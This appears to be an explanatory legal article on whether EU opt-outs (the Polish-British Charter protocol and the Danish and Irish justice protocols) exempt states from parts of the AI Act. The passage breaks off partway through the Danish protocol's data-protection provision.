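# Member-State Opt-Outs and the EU AI Act: Charter Protocol, Danish and Irish Exemptions, and the Single Market for AI

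## What is an opt-out, and how does the AI Act bind member states?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It dates from June 2024, and its main rules take effect in stages up to August 2028. An opt-out is a legal arrangement that exempts a named member state from an EU rule. Denmark, for example, has an opt-out from the euro.

Two sets of arrangements come up most often in connection with AI. The first is a protocol that Poland and the United Kingdom obtained on the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, the EU's bill of rights, which has been binding since December 2009. The second is a pair of protocols that keep Denmark and Ireland outside much of the EU's law on borders, courts and policing. Both sets are relevant to the AI Act because it deals with fundamental rights and police work. A wider question is whether they set a precedent for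 releasing states from other parts of the Act, and whether such releases would lower safety standards, let developers escape the rules or split the single market.

### Why a regulation normally binds every state

EU law has two ranks. Primary law, the higher rank, consists of the EU treaties, the Charter, and the protocols, which are annexed to the treaties and have the same legal rank. Changing primary law requires the agreement of every member state. Secondary law consists of the regulations, directives and decisions that the EU institutions adopt under powers the treaties give them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can strike down secondary law that conflicts with primary law. A protocol can therefore exempt one state from part of a regulation, and a regulation cannot remove that exemption.

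The AI Act is a regulation, which under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". "Binding in its entirety" means that a government cannot choose which of the rules to accept. "Directly applicable" means that the rules take effect without a national law to reproduce them, so companies in Lisbon and Riga face the same text from the same day. A directive, by contrast, binds states to a result and leaves them to choose the form and methods. States still have to legislate on some matters under the AI Act, such as naming supervisory authorities and setting penalties, but this is mostly to apply rules that the EU has already fixed.

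A government can also be bound by a regulation it voted against. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote, passed the AI Act under the ordinary legislative procedure. Under this procedure, the Council normally decides by qualified majority, which requires 55 percent of the states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. No single government has a veto, which is much of why an opt-out is attractive.

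### Four arrangements that people call opt-outs

In political debate, "opt-out" refers to at least four different things, only one of which permanently exempts a named state from a rule.

An opt-out is a treaty exemption, set out in a protocol, that frees a named member state from EU measures in a particular field of law. Under such protocols, several of the AI Act's rules on police use of AI do not bind Ireland or Denmark, according to the European Commission's *Recital 40* and *Recital 41* pages.

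An interpretive protocol has the same rank as a treaty exemption, but it only guides how courts read a rule that still applies. The standard example is the protocol on the Charter. The Court of Justice has held that it exempts neither Poland nor the United Kingdom, although it looks like an exemption for both.

Some laws contain an option, a choice open to every state on the same terms. Article 5(5) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains one. The Act bans police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other bodily features, but each state may allow its police the narrow exceptions the Act lists.

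A temporary derogation allows a state to depart from a rule for a limited time and on stated conditions. For instance, under Article 46 of the AI Act, a national authority may, for exceptional reasons such as public security, allow a particular high-risk system onto its country's market before the required checks are complete.

Treaty exemptions are harder to create than options or derogations. Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council can add an option or a derogation to a law, and can later remove it. All 27 states must agree to a new treaty exemption, and all 27 must agree to remove one unless the state that holds it gives it up. So a precedent for an option is weak evidence that a government could get an exemption.

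The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This limit on the Act's scope can be large in practice, but it is the same for all 27 states, so it is not an opt-out.

### What the Act requires, and of whom

The Act mostly regulates uses of AI, based on the harm they could cause. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview by the EU's executive, sets out four levels of risk.

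Nine banned practices are at the top. They include social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and, subject to the exceptions above, real-time identification of people by police. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026.

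Below the bans come high-risk systems, which carry most of the Act's obligations. A system can fall into this category in two ways:

- It serves a purpose on a list in Annex III of the Act. These are the "stand-alone" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers, marks exams or identifies people from a distance.
- It is a safety component of a product that EU product law already covers (Annex I), or is itself such a product, and the product needs an assessment by a third party. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

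A system with an Annex III purpose is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgment and must document it before selling the system. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

Systems at the two lower levels face fewer duties. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules, such as marking synthetic images and audio as artificial. Most AI systems are minimal-risk and have almost no duties attached.

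The Act divides duties for high-risk systems between providers and deployers. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Its central duty is to manage risk throughout the system's life. It must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16*, a law firm's copy of the provision on providers, lists further duties: keeping documentation and logs, putting the system through a conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that it meets the requirements), signing a declaration of conformity, affixing the CE mark also used on toys and electronics, and registering.

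A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity, such as a bank, a hospital or a police force. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its performance. Public bodies generally must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. The existing Danish and Irish exemptions concern what police forces do with AI, so a company that sells police a high-risk system keeps its duties as a provider.

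The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other firms' products, like the models behind today's chatbots. Their providers must document the model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could do large-scale damage, the Act classifies it as carrying systemic risk. Its provider must then also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

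Recital 31 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act this year, confirms that the Commission has exclusive competence to supervise these models. The regulation also gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm, a larger role in supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. National authorities still supervise some of those systems, including the ones in law enforcement, border management, the courts and finance, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

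### Two aims and two legal bases

Under Article 1, the AI Act aims to improve the internal market and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and Charter rights. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, traces the Act to two worries, that existing law left gaps in protection and that member states might fill those gaps with divergent rules. The second worry had some basis, since certain states had already explored national rules, according to recital 3.

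The legislators chose harmonisation, which replaces differing national rules with one EU rule. Under Recital 1, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. The Act therefore limits governments that want stricter rules as well as those that want laxer ones. Releasing one state from the Act could reduce protection for people there if the state lowered its standards, or leave companies with a second set of rules to follow if it adopted stricter or merely different ones.

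The EU can legislate only where a treaty article gives it the power, and lawyers call that article the law's legal basis. The AI Act has two. Nearly all of it rests on Article 114 TFEU, which empowers Parliament and the Council to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. A small part rests on Article 16 TFEU, which covers the protection of personal data. Recital 3 assigns three sets of rules to Article 16, all of them about law enforcement:

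- restrictions on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database;
- restrictions on assessing the risk that a particular person will commit a crime;
- restrictions on biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups, such as by ethnicity or religion, on the basis of bodily data.

A rule's legal basis decides how far an existing opt-out can reach. The Danish and Irish protocols can release those two countries from police rules that rest on Article 16, but not from rules that rest on Article 114. The ban on social scoring, the duties of high-risk providers and the whole regime for general-purpose models therefore apply in Denmark and Ireland as they do in the other member states.

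The 2026 amendment is based on Article 114 alone, so the new ban on AI-generated sexual images binds Denmark and Ireland too, even though it is in the same article of the Act as the police rules from which both countries are exempt.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus on AI was the first formal amendment of the Act. Parliament adopted it in June 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) noted. Its most consequential change was to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. According to the preamble, this was because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them.

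The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Recital 40 and Article 1(40) of the European Union's published amending regulation confirm both new high-risk dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for states to name authorities and set penalties |
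| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the bans and of the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI-generated sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) |

The deadline for stand-alone systems is thus 16 months later than the original date of 2 August 2026, and the deadline for systems in regulated products is a year later than first set. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers must bring any of these systems intended for public authorities into compliance by 2 August 2030.

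The delay also covers Article 26(10), one of the rules at the centre of the Danish and Irish exemptions. It governs post-remote biometric identification, in which police search recorded footage for a face. The article does not bind any police force in the EU until December 2027, so an exemption from it makes no difference before then.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a critic of the Act's burdens, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mainly gained time. That is a fair description of the new dates, which postpone the high-risk rules without settling whether those rules are too demanding. It fits less well with the new ban or the AI Office's wider powers, which are substantive changes.

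### Has any government asked to leave?

The amendment is the closest thing so far to a test of how governments get relief from the AI Act. The rules were hard to apply on time, so governments postponed them for everyone. The amendment's recitals do not exempt any named state.

Public debate since then has been about how firmly to apply the Act. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, and that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

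It is harder to establish whether any government has formally requested a general opt-out. The amendment contains no sign of such a request, but much of the bargaining in the Council happens in private, and a government could have raised the idea without leaving a public record. A general opt-out from the AI Act is best treated as hypothetical, unlike the Danish and Irish exemptions, which are already law.

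## Did the Charter protocol exempt Poland and the United Kingdom from anything?

Protocol No 30, on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, is a weak precedent, even though it names two states and concerns rights that the AI Act aims to protect. In 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that Poland and the United Kingdom both had to comply with the Charter. The Court did not decide how the protocol affects one group of social rights, where it is most likely to have any effect.

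### The text, clause by clause

The Charter began in 2000 as a political declaration. The Treaty of Lisbon, signed in December 2007, made it binding in 2009. It applies to the EU's own institutions and, under its Article 51, to member states only when they implement EU law. Poland and the UK obtained their protocol during the Lisbon negotiations. Some documents from the period call it Protocol No 7, its number in the treaty as signed.

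The protocol, as printed in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), has only two articles.

Under Article 1(1) of the protocol, the Charter "does not extend the ability" of the Court of Justice, or of any Polish or British court, to find that Polish or British law or official conduct conflicts with the rights in the Charter. The word "extend" matters because courts already had this ability before the Charter became binding. Zrno (2010) recounts in *Protocol on the Application of the Charter of Fundamental Rights* that the Court of Justice had protected fundamental rights since 1969 as "general principles" of EU law. It drew them from national constitutions and human rights treaties, above all the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 1(1) prevents the Charter from adding to the courts' powers but leaves those older powers in place.

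Article 1(2) covers Title IV of the Charter ("Solidarity"), which contains social and economic rights such as collective bargaining, protection against unjustified dismissal, social security and health care. Under the protocol, nothing in Title IV "creates justiciable rights" (ones a court can enforce) against Poland or the UK, unless that country has provided for them in its own law.

Under Article 2, a Charter provision that refers to national laws and practices, such as the right to marry, applies to Poland or the UK only to the extent that the country's own law or practice recognises the right.

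The recitals, which explain the purpose of the protocol's two articles, are hard to reconcile with an exemption. They describe the aim as "clarifying" how the Charter applies. They require Polish and British courts to apply it strictly in line with the official explanations of where each right comes from, which would be pointless if the Charter did not apply there at all. They also describe the Charter as creating no new rights and preserve all the two states' other obligations under EU law.

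### Why London and Warsaw wanted it

The British government was worried about labour law. Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General during the negotiations, drafted the protocol. He told MPs that the government wanted no new rights and did not want courts to enforce social and economic rights that Parliament had not put into law (European Scrutiny Committee, *The Application of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights in the UK*, 2014).

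British ministers described the result inconsistently. On 25 June 2007 Tony Blair, then prime minister, told the House of Commons that Britain had an "opt-out" from the Charter as well as from EU justice and home affairs law, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the draft protocol on the application of the Charter* (2013). But the Department for Work and Pensions told a parliamentary inquiry that the protocol was not an opt-out, and the justice secretary, Jack Straw, told the same inquiry that it only put beyond doubt what was already clear from the Charter. Blair's statement contradicts the argument, made in 2013 by Carl Gardner, a former government lawyer who writes the blog Head of Legal, that Labour ministers had never claimed an opt-out.

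Poland had almost the opposite concerns. Conservative politicians and the Catholic Church feared that the EU would use the Charter to impose its standards on abortion, euthanasia and same-sex marriage. Jarosław Kaczyński's conservative government initiated Poland's participation in the protocol, and Zrno found that Poland adopted the British text without negotiating its content. Donald Tusk's liberal government, which took office in late 2007, kept the protocol because it needed conservative votes in parliament to ratify the Lisbon Treaty.

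The two declarations that Poland attached to the treaty show how poorly the British text suited the country. In Declaration 61 Poland insisted that the Charter does not affect a state's right to legislate on public morality and family law, subjects that the protocol never mentions. In Declaration 62 it invoked the Solidarity trade union movement and promised to fully respect social and labour rights, including the Title IV rights that the protocol restricts. A declaration ranks below a protocol and cannot cancel it, but Declaration 62 would make it awkward for a Polish government to argue that it had wanted to escape those rights.

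### The House of Lords finding of 2008

Before any court had interpreted the protocol, the House of Lords Select Committee on European Union concluded in its *Tenth Report* that it was "not an opt-out from the Charter". The committee said the Charter would apply in the UK even if the protocol affected how courts read the Charter. It thought the protocol should not make the Charter apply differently in Poland and the UK than in other member states, and regretted that governments had not made the protocol cover all member states. The Lords Select Committee on Constitution, in its *Sixth Report*, agreed that the protocol was a clarification.

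The committee's witnesses disagreed about what the protocol was for. Alan Dashwood, a law professor, saw it as additional but unnecessary protection, while his colleague Jo Shaw called it a "Declaration masquerading as a Protocol". Steve Peers, a specialist in EU law, gave the most useful analysis. He argued that if Charter rights are the same as the general principles that the Court already enforces, the protocol is meaningless, because a claimant can rely on those principles instead. If the Charter goes further, the protocol might matter for the rights that go beyond the general principles, but it would still not exclude the Charter entirely.

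### The ruling in N.S.

The question reached the Court of Justice through an Afghan man's asylum case. According to the European Database of Asylum Law's *Joined cases of N.S. v United Kingdom and M.E. v Ireland*, the Greek authorities arrested him in 2008, released him with an order to leave, and later expelled him to Turkey, where he was detained for two months in appalling conditions. He escaped, reached the UK and claimed asylum.

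Under the EU's Dublin Regulation, one member state is responsible for each asylum claim, often the one where the applicant first entered the EU. The UK decided to send the asylum seeker back to Greece. Article 3(2) allows a state to examine a claim that is another state's responsibility. He asked the Home Secretary to do so, arguing that his fundamental rights would be at risk in Greece.

In the High Court, the Home Secretary argued that the protocol prevented the Charter from applying in the UK, and the judge was inclined to agree. The government dropped this argument on appeal and, according to the European Parliament report, told the Court of Appeal that the protocol was meant to explain the Charter's effect in the UK. The Court of Appeal still asked the Court of Justice whether the protocol qualified the UK's obligations in any way. The Court of Justice heard the case together with a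 similar one from Ireland, which has no such protocol.

Advocate General Verica Trstenjak gave her opinion on 22 September 2011. An Advocate General proposes a solution to the Court of Justice (ECJ), which is free to reject it. According to the Court's press release, she thought the protocol could not amount to a "general opt-out". *The ECJ on Aslyum, Greece & the UK Protocol*, an unsigned blog post about the case, notes that she considered the question "easily answered".

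The Court agreed with her on 21 December 2011. It sat as a Grand Chamber, the larger panel it uses for important cases. Its reasoning, in the extracts reproduced in FRA's *CJEU* (2011), a case summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, takes up only a few paragraphs:

- The wording of Article 1(1) does not call into question that the Charter applies in the UK and Poland.
- The recitals confirm this. One requires the courts of both countries to apply and interpret the Charter, and another describes it as reaffirming existing rights without creating new ones.
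- Article 1(1) therefore explains Article 51 of the Charter, the provision on when the Charter binds member states. It does not exempt either state from complying with the Charter, or stop their courts from ensuring that they comply.

The Court then applied the Charter to the UK in the same way as to Ireland. Article 4 prohibits inhuman or degrading treatment, and the Court held that a state may not transfer an asylum seeker if it cannot be unaware of systemic failings in the other country's asylum system that create a real risk of such treatment.

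Six days before the judgment, Advocate General Juliane Kokott had reached the same view in a Polish case. *British-Polish Protocol in light of the Court of Justice* reports that she considered the protocol a clarification and a guide to interpretation. According to Judging the Charter's *Bonda*, the farmer Łukasz Bonda had applied for EU subsidies on 212.78 hectares when he was farming 113.49. He lost subsidy payments and was then prosecuted, which raised the question of whether Poland was punishing him twice for the same act. Kokott's opinion is useful because it came from a Polish prosecution, whereas N.S. was about British conduct.

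### The literal reading of Article 1(1)

N.S. rules out the claim that the Charter does not apply in Poland or the UK, but the protocol may still have a narrower effect. If the Charter contains a right that goes beyond the older general principles, a court's power to use that right to set aside a Polish law would come from the Charter alone. Article 1(1), read literally, seems to deny courts that power. Goldsmith himself raised this possibility in 2008, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *The EU Charter* (2011). He said the protocol "would indeed have teeth" if courts tried to "conjure new or extended rights out of the Charter".

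N.S. did not test this reading, because the European Convention on Human Rights also prohibits inhuman treatment. Some parties argued that the Charter offered wider protection than the Convention, but Goldsmith explained to the European Scrutiny Committee that little difference remained, because the Strasbourg court had broadened its interpretation of the Convention while the case was pending.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Charter contains any new rights. Four of them discussed *Test-Achats*, a Belgian case, with the committee in 2014. The Court of Justice had cited the Charter's articles on equality when it struck down a clause in an EU directive that let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Martin Howe, a barrister, thought the Charter had changed the legal standard, since many member states had allowed such pricing. The other three witnesses, David Anderson, Paul Craig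 and Sionaidh Douglas-Scott, did not think the Charter had extended EU law. Craig thought the Court would have reached exactly the same result from the general principles. His view seems more likely, as sex equality was already well established in EU law, but Howe's objection shows that the line between an old right and a new one is debatable.

Mr Justice Mostyn made the best-known judicial complaint about N.S. in the High Court case *AB, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2013). A failed asylum seeker argued that British officials had breached the Charter by disclosing his personal data. Mostyn wrote that he was "surprised, to say the least", because he was sure that the UK and Poland had secured an opt-out at Lisbon. In his view, the governments had clearly agreed that the Charter would create no new enforceable rights in British courts, and the protocol misleadingly described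 the Charter as containing none. He concluded that N.S. had made the whole Charter, with its many additional rights, part of British law.

Mostyn was right that N.S. denied the UK an opt-out and that the Charter covers more than the European Convention, as Gardner accepted on Head of Legal. But Gardner replied that most of the additional rights come from existing EU law, which already bound the UK. Goldsmith told MPs that the judge "got that wrong", and pointed to the passage in N.S. where the Court relied on the recital that the Charter creates no new rights. Chris Grayling, the justice secretary, also rejected Mostyn's analysis. He said the government would look for another case to settle the point, since it had won this one and so could not appeal.

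The literal reading is therefore available in theory but very hard to use. A government would have to persuade the Court that a particular Charter right is new, when the Court's reasoning in N.S. rests on the premise that the Charter contains no new rights.

### The social rights that N.S. left open

Article 1(2) is more likely to change the outcome of a case, but the Court declined to interpret it because the asylum seekers' claims did not involve Title IV. Trstenjak thought it "appears to rule out" new rights that people could derive from Title IV and enforce against Poland or the UK. The Lords Select Committee on the European Union also believed it would prevent the Court from treating Title IV rights as enforceable against the UK.

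The committee expected this to matter little because it thought the Court very unlikely to treat Title IV rights as enforceable against any member state. The Charter distinguishes rights from "principles", which courts can use only to interpret or review the laws that put them into effect, and much of Title IV looks like principles. The first case fitted that prediction. In *Association de médiation sociale* (January 2014), the Court held that Article 27, on informing and consulting workers, was not specific enough for one private party to enforce against another. But in *Bauer*, a pair of German cases from November 2018, it held that workers can rely directly on the right to paid annual leave in Article 31(2). At least one Title IV right is therefore enforceable, and Article 1(2) of the protocol could in principle produce a different result in Poland.

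Even so, the protocol could change the outcome of few cases. Article 1(2) does not apply where national law already provides the right, and Polish law provides for paid leave, as an EU directive requires. Nor does the protocol affect rights that workers have under other EU legislation or the general principles of EU law. It would decide a case only if the claimant had nothing to rely on except Title IV. Zrno, drawing on a comparison of the Charter with Poland's constitution and treaty obligations, found few differences between them, so such cases should be rare. The Court does not appear to have decided one.

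### The Czech request

The Czech Republic tried to join the protocol after the Lisbon negotiations had ended. Its president, Václav Klaus, gave as his reason that the Charter might cast doubt on the validity of the Beneš decrees, under which Czechoslovakia had expropriated and deported ethnic Germans after the Second World War. In October 2009 the leaders of the member states promised to extend the protocol to the Czech Republic when they concluded the next accession treaty, and the Czech government submitted a formal proposal in September 2011.

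The Czech Senate objected in October 2011 that the protocol would lower the protection of Czech citizens' rights. In May 2013 the European Parliament's constitutional affairs committee reported that no Czech party still believed the decrees were in legal doubt, and that the government was continuing mainly because EU leaders had promised to accept its request. The committee's main objection, which followed from N.S., was that extending the protocol would only add confusion if it had no legal effect, and that people in the countries concerned would lose protection if courts ever gave it one.

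Parliament voted that month to ask EU leaders not to examine the proposal. A new Czech government under Bohuslav Sobotka withdrew the request in February 2014. The Czechs gave up after more than four years, even though every other government had promised them the protocol and it would probably have changed nothing. This suggests how difficult it would be to obtain a protocol with real effects on the AI Act.

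### Poland after Brexit

The UK left the EU in January 2020, and the Charter stopped being part of its domestic law at the end of that year. The protocol still names both countries, but in practice it now concerns only Poland.

Polish governments have gained little from the protocol. The European Parliament report found that Polish judges appeared to disregard it completely, and that politicians were debating whether to withdraw from it. Poland invoked the protocol when the Commission sued over the lowering of the retirement age for Supreme Court judges. In *Commission v Poland* (C-619/18, June 2019), the Court of Justice repeated that the protocol does not exempt Poland from the Charter, and added that it does not affect the treaty article at issue, which requires effective judicial protection. When Poland's Constitutional Tribunal challenged the primacy of EU law in October 2021, it relied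 on the Polish constitution.

The clearest sign that the protocol failed came in November 2025, in a case about same-sex marriage, the subject that had worried Polish conservatives most. The Polish authorities had refused to register the marriage of two men who married in Germany. In *Wojewoda Mazowiecki* (C-713/23), the Court held that Poland must recognise a same-sex marriage that EU citizens lawfully concluded while living in another member state. It based this on the right to free movement, read together with the Charter's provisions on private life and discrimination, so the Charter helped to produce a result that the protocol's Polish supporters had hoped to prevent. Poland still does not have to allow such marriages under its own law, which was part of what Declaration 61 sought to protect.

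### Why Polish AI duties are unaffected

Many duties in the AI Act, including providers' risk management and public bodies' impact assessments, refer to fundamental rights. Poland could not use the protocol to avoid them, even on a generous reading.

The duties come from the AI Act, and the protocol's recitals preserve Poland's other obligations under EU law. Article 1(1) covers only Polish laws and the conduct of the Polish state, so it does not help a private company in Warsaw that sells recruitment software. The AI Act's recitals are consistent with this reading, since they set out which police rules do not bind Ireland and Denmark and contain nothing similar for Poland.

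Title IV makes little difference here. The Act's preamble lists workers' rights and consumer protection, which both appear in Title IV, among the rights that AI can harm. But Article 26(7) of the Act already requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Polish workers can rely on that rule without showing that Article 27 of the Charter is enforceable. The protocol might matter if a worker relied on Title IV alone to challenge a Polish law on AI at work, in a situation that neither the Act nor other EU legislation covered. However, the Charter binds Poland only when it implements EU law, so many such cases would fail anyway.

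N.S. also limits how Poland can use the choices the Act leaves to governments. The UK had argued that it was not implementing EU law when it decided whether to examine an asylum claim under Article 3(2) of the Dublin Regulation. The Court disagreed, because the regulation itself granted that discretion and made it part of the common asylum system. The same reasoning should apply if Poland uses its option under the AI Act to let police identify people in public in real time. A Polish law allowing this would have to comply with the Charter, including its rules on privacy and personal data.

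## How do the Danish and Irish opt-outs work, and which AI rules do they remove?

Unlike the Charter protocol, the protocols for Denmark and Ireland exempt those states from parts of EU law. Protocol No 22 exempts the Danish police from the AI Act's limits on live facial recognition and from some of its rules on crime prediction, biometric categorisation and searches of recorded footage. Protocol No 21 gives the Irish police the same exemptions, subject to one condition. Neither protocol exempts companies that sell AI to these forces.

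### Where the opt-outs came from

Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992. To make a second vote winnable, EU leaders met in Edinburgh that December and gave Denmark special terms on the euro, defence, EU citizenship, and justice and home affairs. Danes approved the treaty on those terms in 1993. The justice exemption had little effect at first, because governments still cooperated on policing largely outside the EU's ordinary law-making system. Its effect grew as later treaties moved asylum, borders and finally policing into that system.

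Ireland's exemption dates from the Treaty of Amsterdam, signed in 1997. The UK wanted to keep its own border controls, and Ireland, which shares a passport-free travel area with the UK, did the same. The Treaty of Lisbon widened the exemptions. While governments were ratifying it, Statewatch, a civil liberties group, pointed out that the UK, Ireland and Denmark would have opt-outs from the whole of EU justice and home affairs law. Protocol 21 has applied in its present form since December 2009, according to *Protocol 21 15 Years On* by the IIEA, a Dublin think tank.

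### Denmark is outside and cannot join measure by measure

The Danish and Irish protocols exempt the two countries from measures under Title V of Part Three of the TFEU, on the area of freedom, security and justice. Title V covers borders, asylum, civil and criminal justice, and police cooperation.

Article 1 of the European Union's *Protocol (No 22) on the position of Denmark* (2012) excludes Denmark from the Council's adoption of Title V measures. Under Article 2, neither these measures nor Court of Justice rulings interpreting them bind Denmark. The protocol gives Denmark no general procedure for joining a particular measure.

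The protocol makes an exception for some visa rules, which apply to Denmark as normal. It makes a partial exception for measures that build on the Schengen rules on passport-free travel. Denmark has six months to decide whether to put a new Schengen measure into its national law. If it does, it is bound to the other states under international law rather than EU law. If it refuses, Denmark and the other states "will consider appropriate measures", a vague phrase that gives Denmark a reason to accept. Denmark used this route to adopt the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement.

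Denmark can also change its position without asking the other governments. Article 7 allows it to give up all or part of the protocol. Article 8 allows it to switch to a version in an annex that would let it join measures one at a time, as Ireland does.

The Danish government put that switch to a referendum on 3 December 2015. New rules were about to force Denmark out of Europol, the EU's police agency, and the parties in favour had agreed on 22 EU laws that Denmark would join. Turnout was 72 percent, and 53.1 percent voted against the switch. The parties opposed ranged from the Danish People's Party on the right to the Red–Green Alliance on the left.

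The result later determined how the AI Act applies to Danish police. Denmark's exemption from the AI rules is currently unconditional. After a "yes" vote, it would have depended on which police measures Denmark had joined, because Article 7 of the annex contains the same condition that now limits Ireland's exemption.

Denmark has instead negotiated separate agreements with the EU. Some from the 2000s cover the Dublin asylum system and the recognition of civil judgments. After the referendum, Denmark made cooperation agreements with Europol in 2017 and with Eurojust, the EU's agency for prosecutors, in 2019. These agreements require the EU's consent and can give Denmark less than full membership, such as its observer status on Europol's management board. None of them applies the AI Act's police rules to Denmark.

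### Ireland is outside unless it opts in

The European Union's *Protocol (No 21) on the position of the United Kingdom and Ireland* (2016) also excludes Ireland from Title V measures, but it allows Ireland to join any of them:

- **Before adoption.** Ireland has three months after the Council receives a proposal to notify it that it wants to take part. It then votes on the measure and must comply with it. If the Council cannot reach agreement with Ireland involved, it may go ahead without Ireland after a reasonable time.
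- **After adoption.** Ireland may ask to join at any time, with no deadline. The Commission then checks whether Ireland meets any conditions for participation.
- **Amendments.** Ireland may stay out of an amendment to a law that it has already joined. However, if the Council decides that this makes the law unworkable for the others, Ireland has two months to accept the amendment or it loses the original law as well. It may also have to pay the direct costs of its departure.

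Article 8 of Protocol 21 allows Ireland to give up the whole protocol. But according to the Irish government's *Minister O'Callaghan secures Government approval for the findings of the Review*, ministers accepted recommendations to keep the protocol and to join justice measures "to the maximum extent possible". Ireland first made that second commitment in a declaration attached to the treaties.

### Why legal basis matters: the speeding-fines case

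Whether an opt-out applies depends on a law's legal basis, which the Court of Justice can review. A state can lose an exemption through such a review, as a dispute over traffic fines shows.

In March 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to help authorities trace drivers who commit any of eight offences abroad, including speeding and drink-driving. The country where the offence took place could search the vehicle register of the car's home country and write to the owner. The Commission based the proposal on the EU's transport powers, which have no opt-outs, but the Council and Parliament changed the basis to police cooperation and adopted the directive in October 2011. The change allowed the UK and Ireland to stay out, which they chose to do, and Denmark's protocol excluded it automatically, as Peers (2014) explained on the blog EU Law Analysis.

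The Commission sued to annul the directive. Seven governments, including those of Ireland and the UK, defended its legal basis in police cooperation, and Advocate General Yves Bot agreed with them. The Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the Commission on 6 May 2014 in *European Commission v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (C-43/12).

Under the Court's usual test, the choice of legal basis must rest on objective factors, including the law's aim and content. If a law has two aims and one clearly predominates, that aim determines the legal basis. The directive's stated aim was to protect road users, and the exchange of data served that aim because drivers who expect a fine are more careful. Road safety was already part of transport policy under earlier case law. Police cooperation concerns criminal offences, and the Court found that the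 directive had no direct link to the objectives of Title V.

The Court kept the directive's effects in place for up to 12 months to avoid a gap in the rules. The French text of the judgment, *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2014), shows that Ireland and the UK had asked the Court to limit any extension to states already bound by the directive. They wanted to keep their exemption for a few more months, because a new directive based on the EU's transport powers would bind them.

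The Council adopted the replacement in March 2015. According to *Traffic offenders traceable across the EU* (2015), by the Latvian Presidency of the Council of the EU, the main change was that the rules now covered the UK, Ireland and Denmark, which had until May 2017 to put them into national law. Changing the directive's legal basis was enough to end all three exemptions, even though its aim stayed the same.

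Specialists disliked the Court's reasoning. According to Peers, the Court had ignored that many states enforce traffic rules through criminal law, so the exchanged data would help to prosecute people. He added that the same logic could bring criminal law measures within the EU's internal market powers. *The pillars of the European Union still exist?* (2015), a case note in a law journal, criticised the Court for barely explaining what police cooperation covers. It also explained that the legislators could not have cited both treaty articles because a transport law would bind all 28 member states of the time, while a police law would bind only 25.

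In a 2021 case about extradition after Brexit, the Court rejected a similar argument from people detained in Ireland for surrender to the UK. They argued that the surrender rules, which were part of two broad agreements between the EU and the UK, did not bind Ireland. The Court held that these agreements did not need a separate legal basis in the area of justice, so Ireland had no right to choose whether to opt in, according to IEU Monitoring's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-479/21 PPU*.

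The AI Act's legislators based certain police rules on Article 16 TFEU, the data protection article, and everything else on Article 114, so the Danish and Irish exemptions cover only those police rules. Someone could still argue, following C-43/12, that the police rules are a minor part of an internal market law and should also rest on Article 114. If that argument succeeded, Denmark and Ireland would lose their exemptions. It seems unlikely to succeed, because limits on how police process facial data fit naturally under data protection and both protocols expressly anticipate such rules. The deadline for a direct challenge to the Act passed in 2024, so the issue could now reach the Court only through another case, such as a reference from a national court.

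### How the opt-outs reach data protection rules

Article 16 TFEU is outside Title V, so an opt-out limited to Title V would not cover data protection rules for the police. The Lisbon negotiators closed this gap with Article 2a of the Danish protocol and Article 6a of the Irish one.

Under Article 2a, a rule does not bind Denmark if it meets three conditions:

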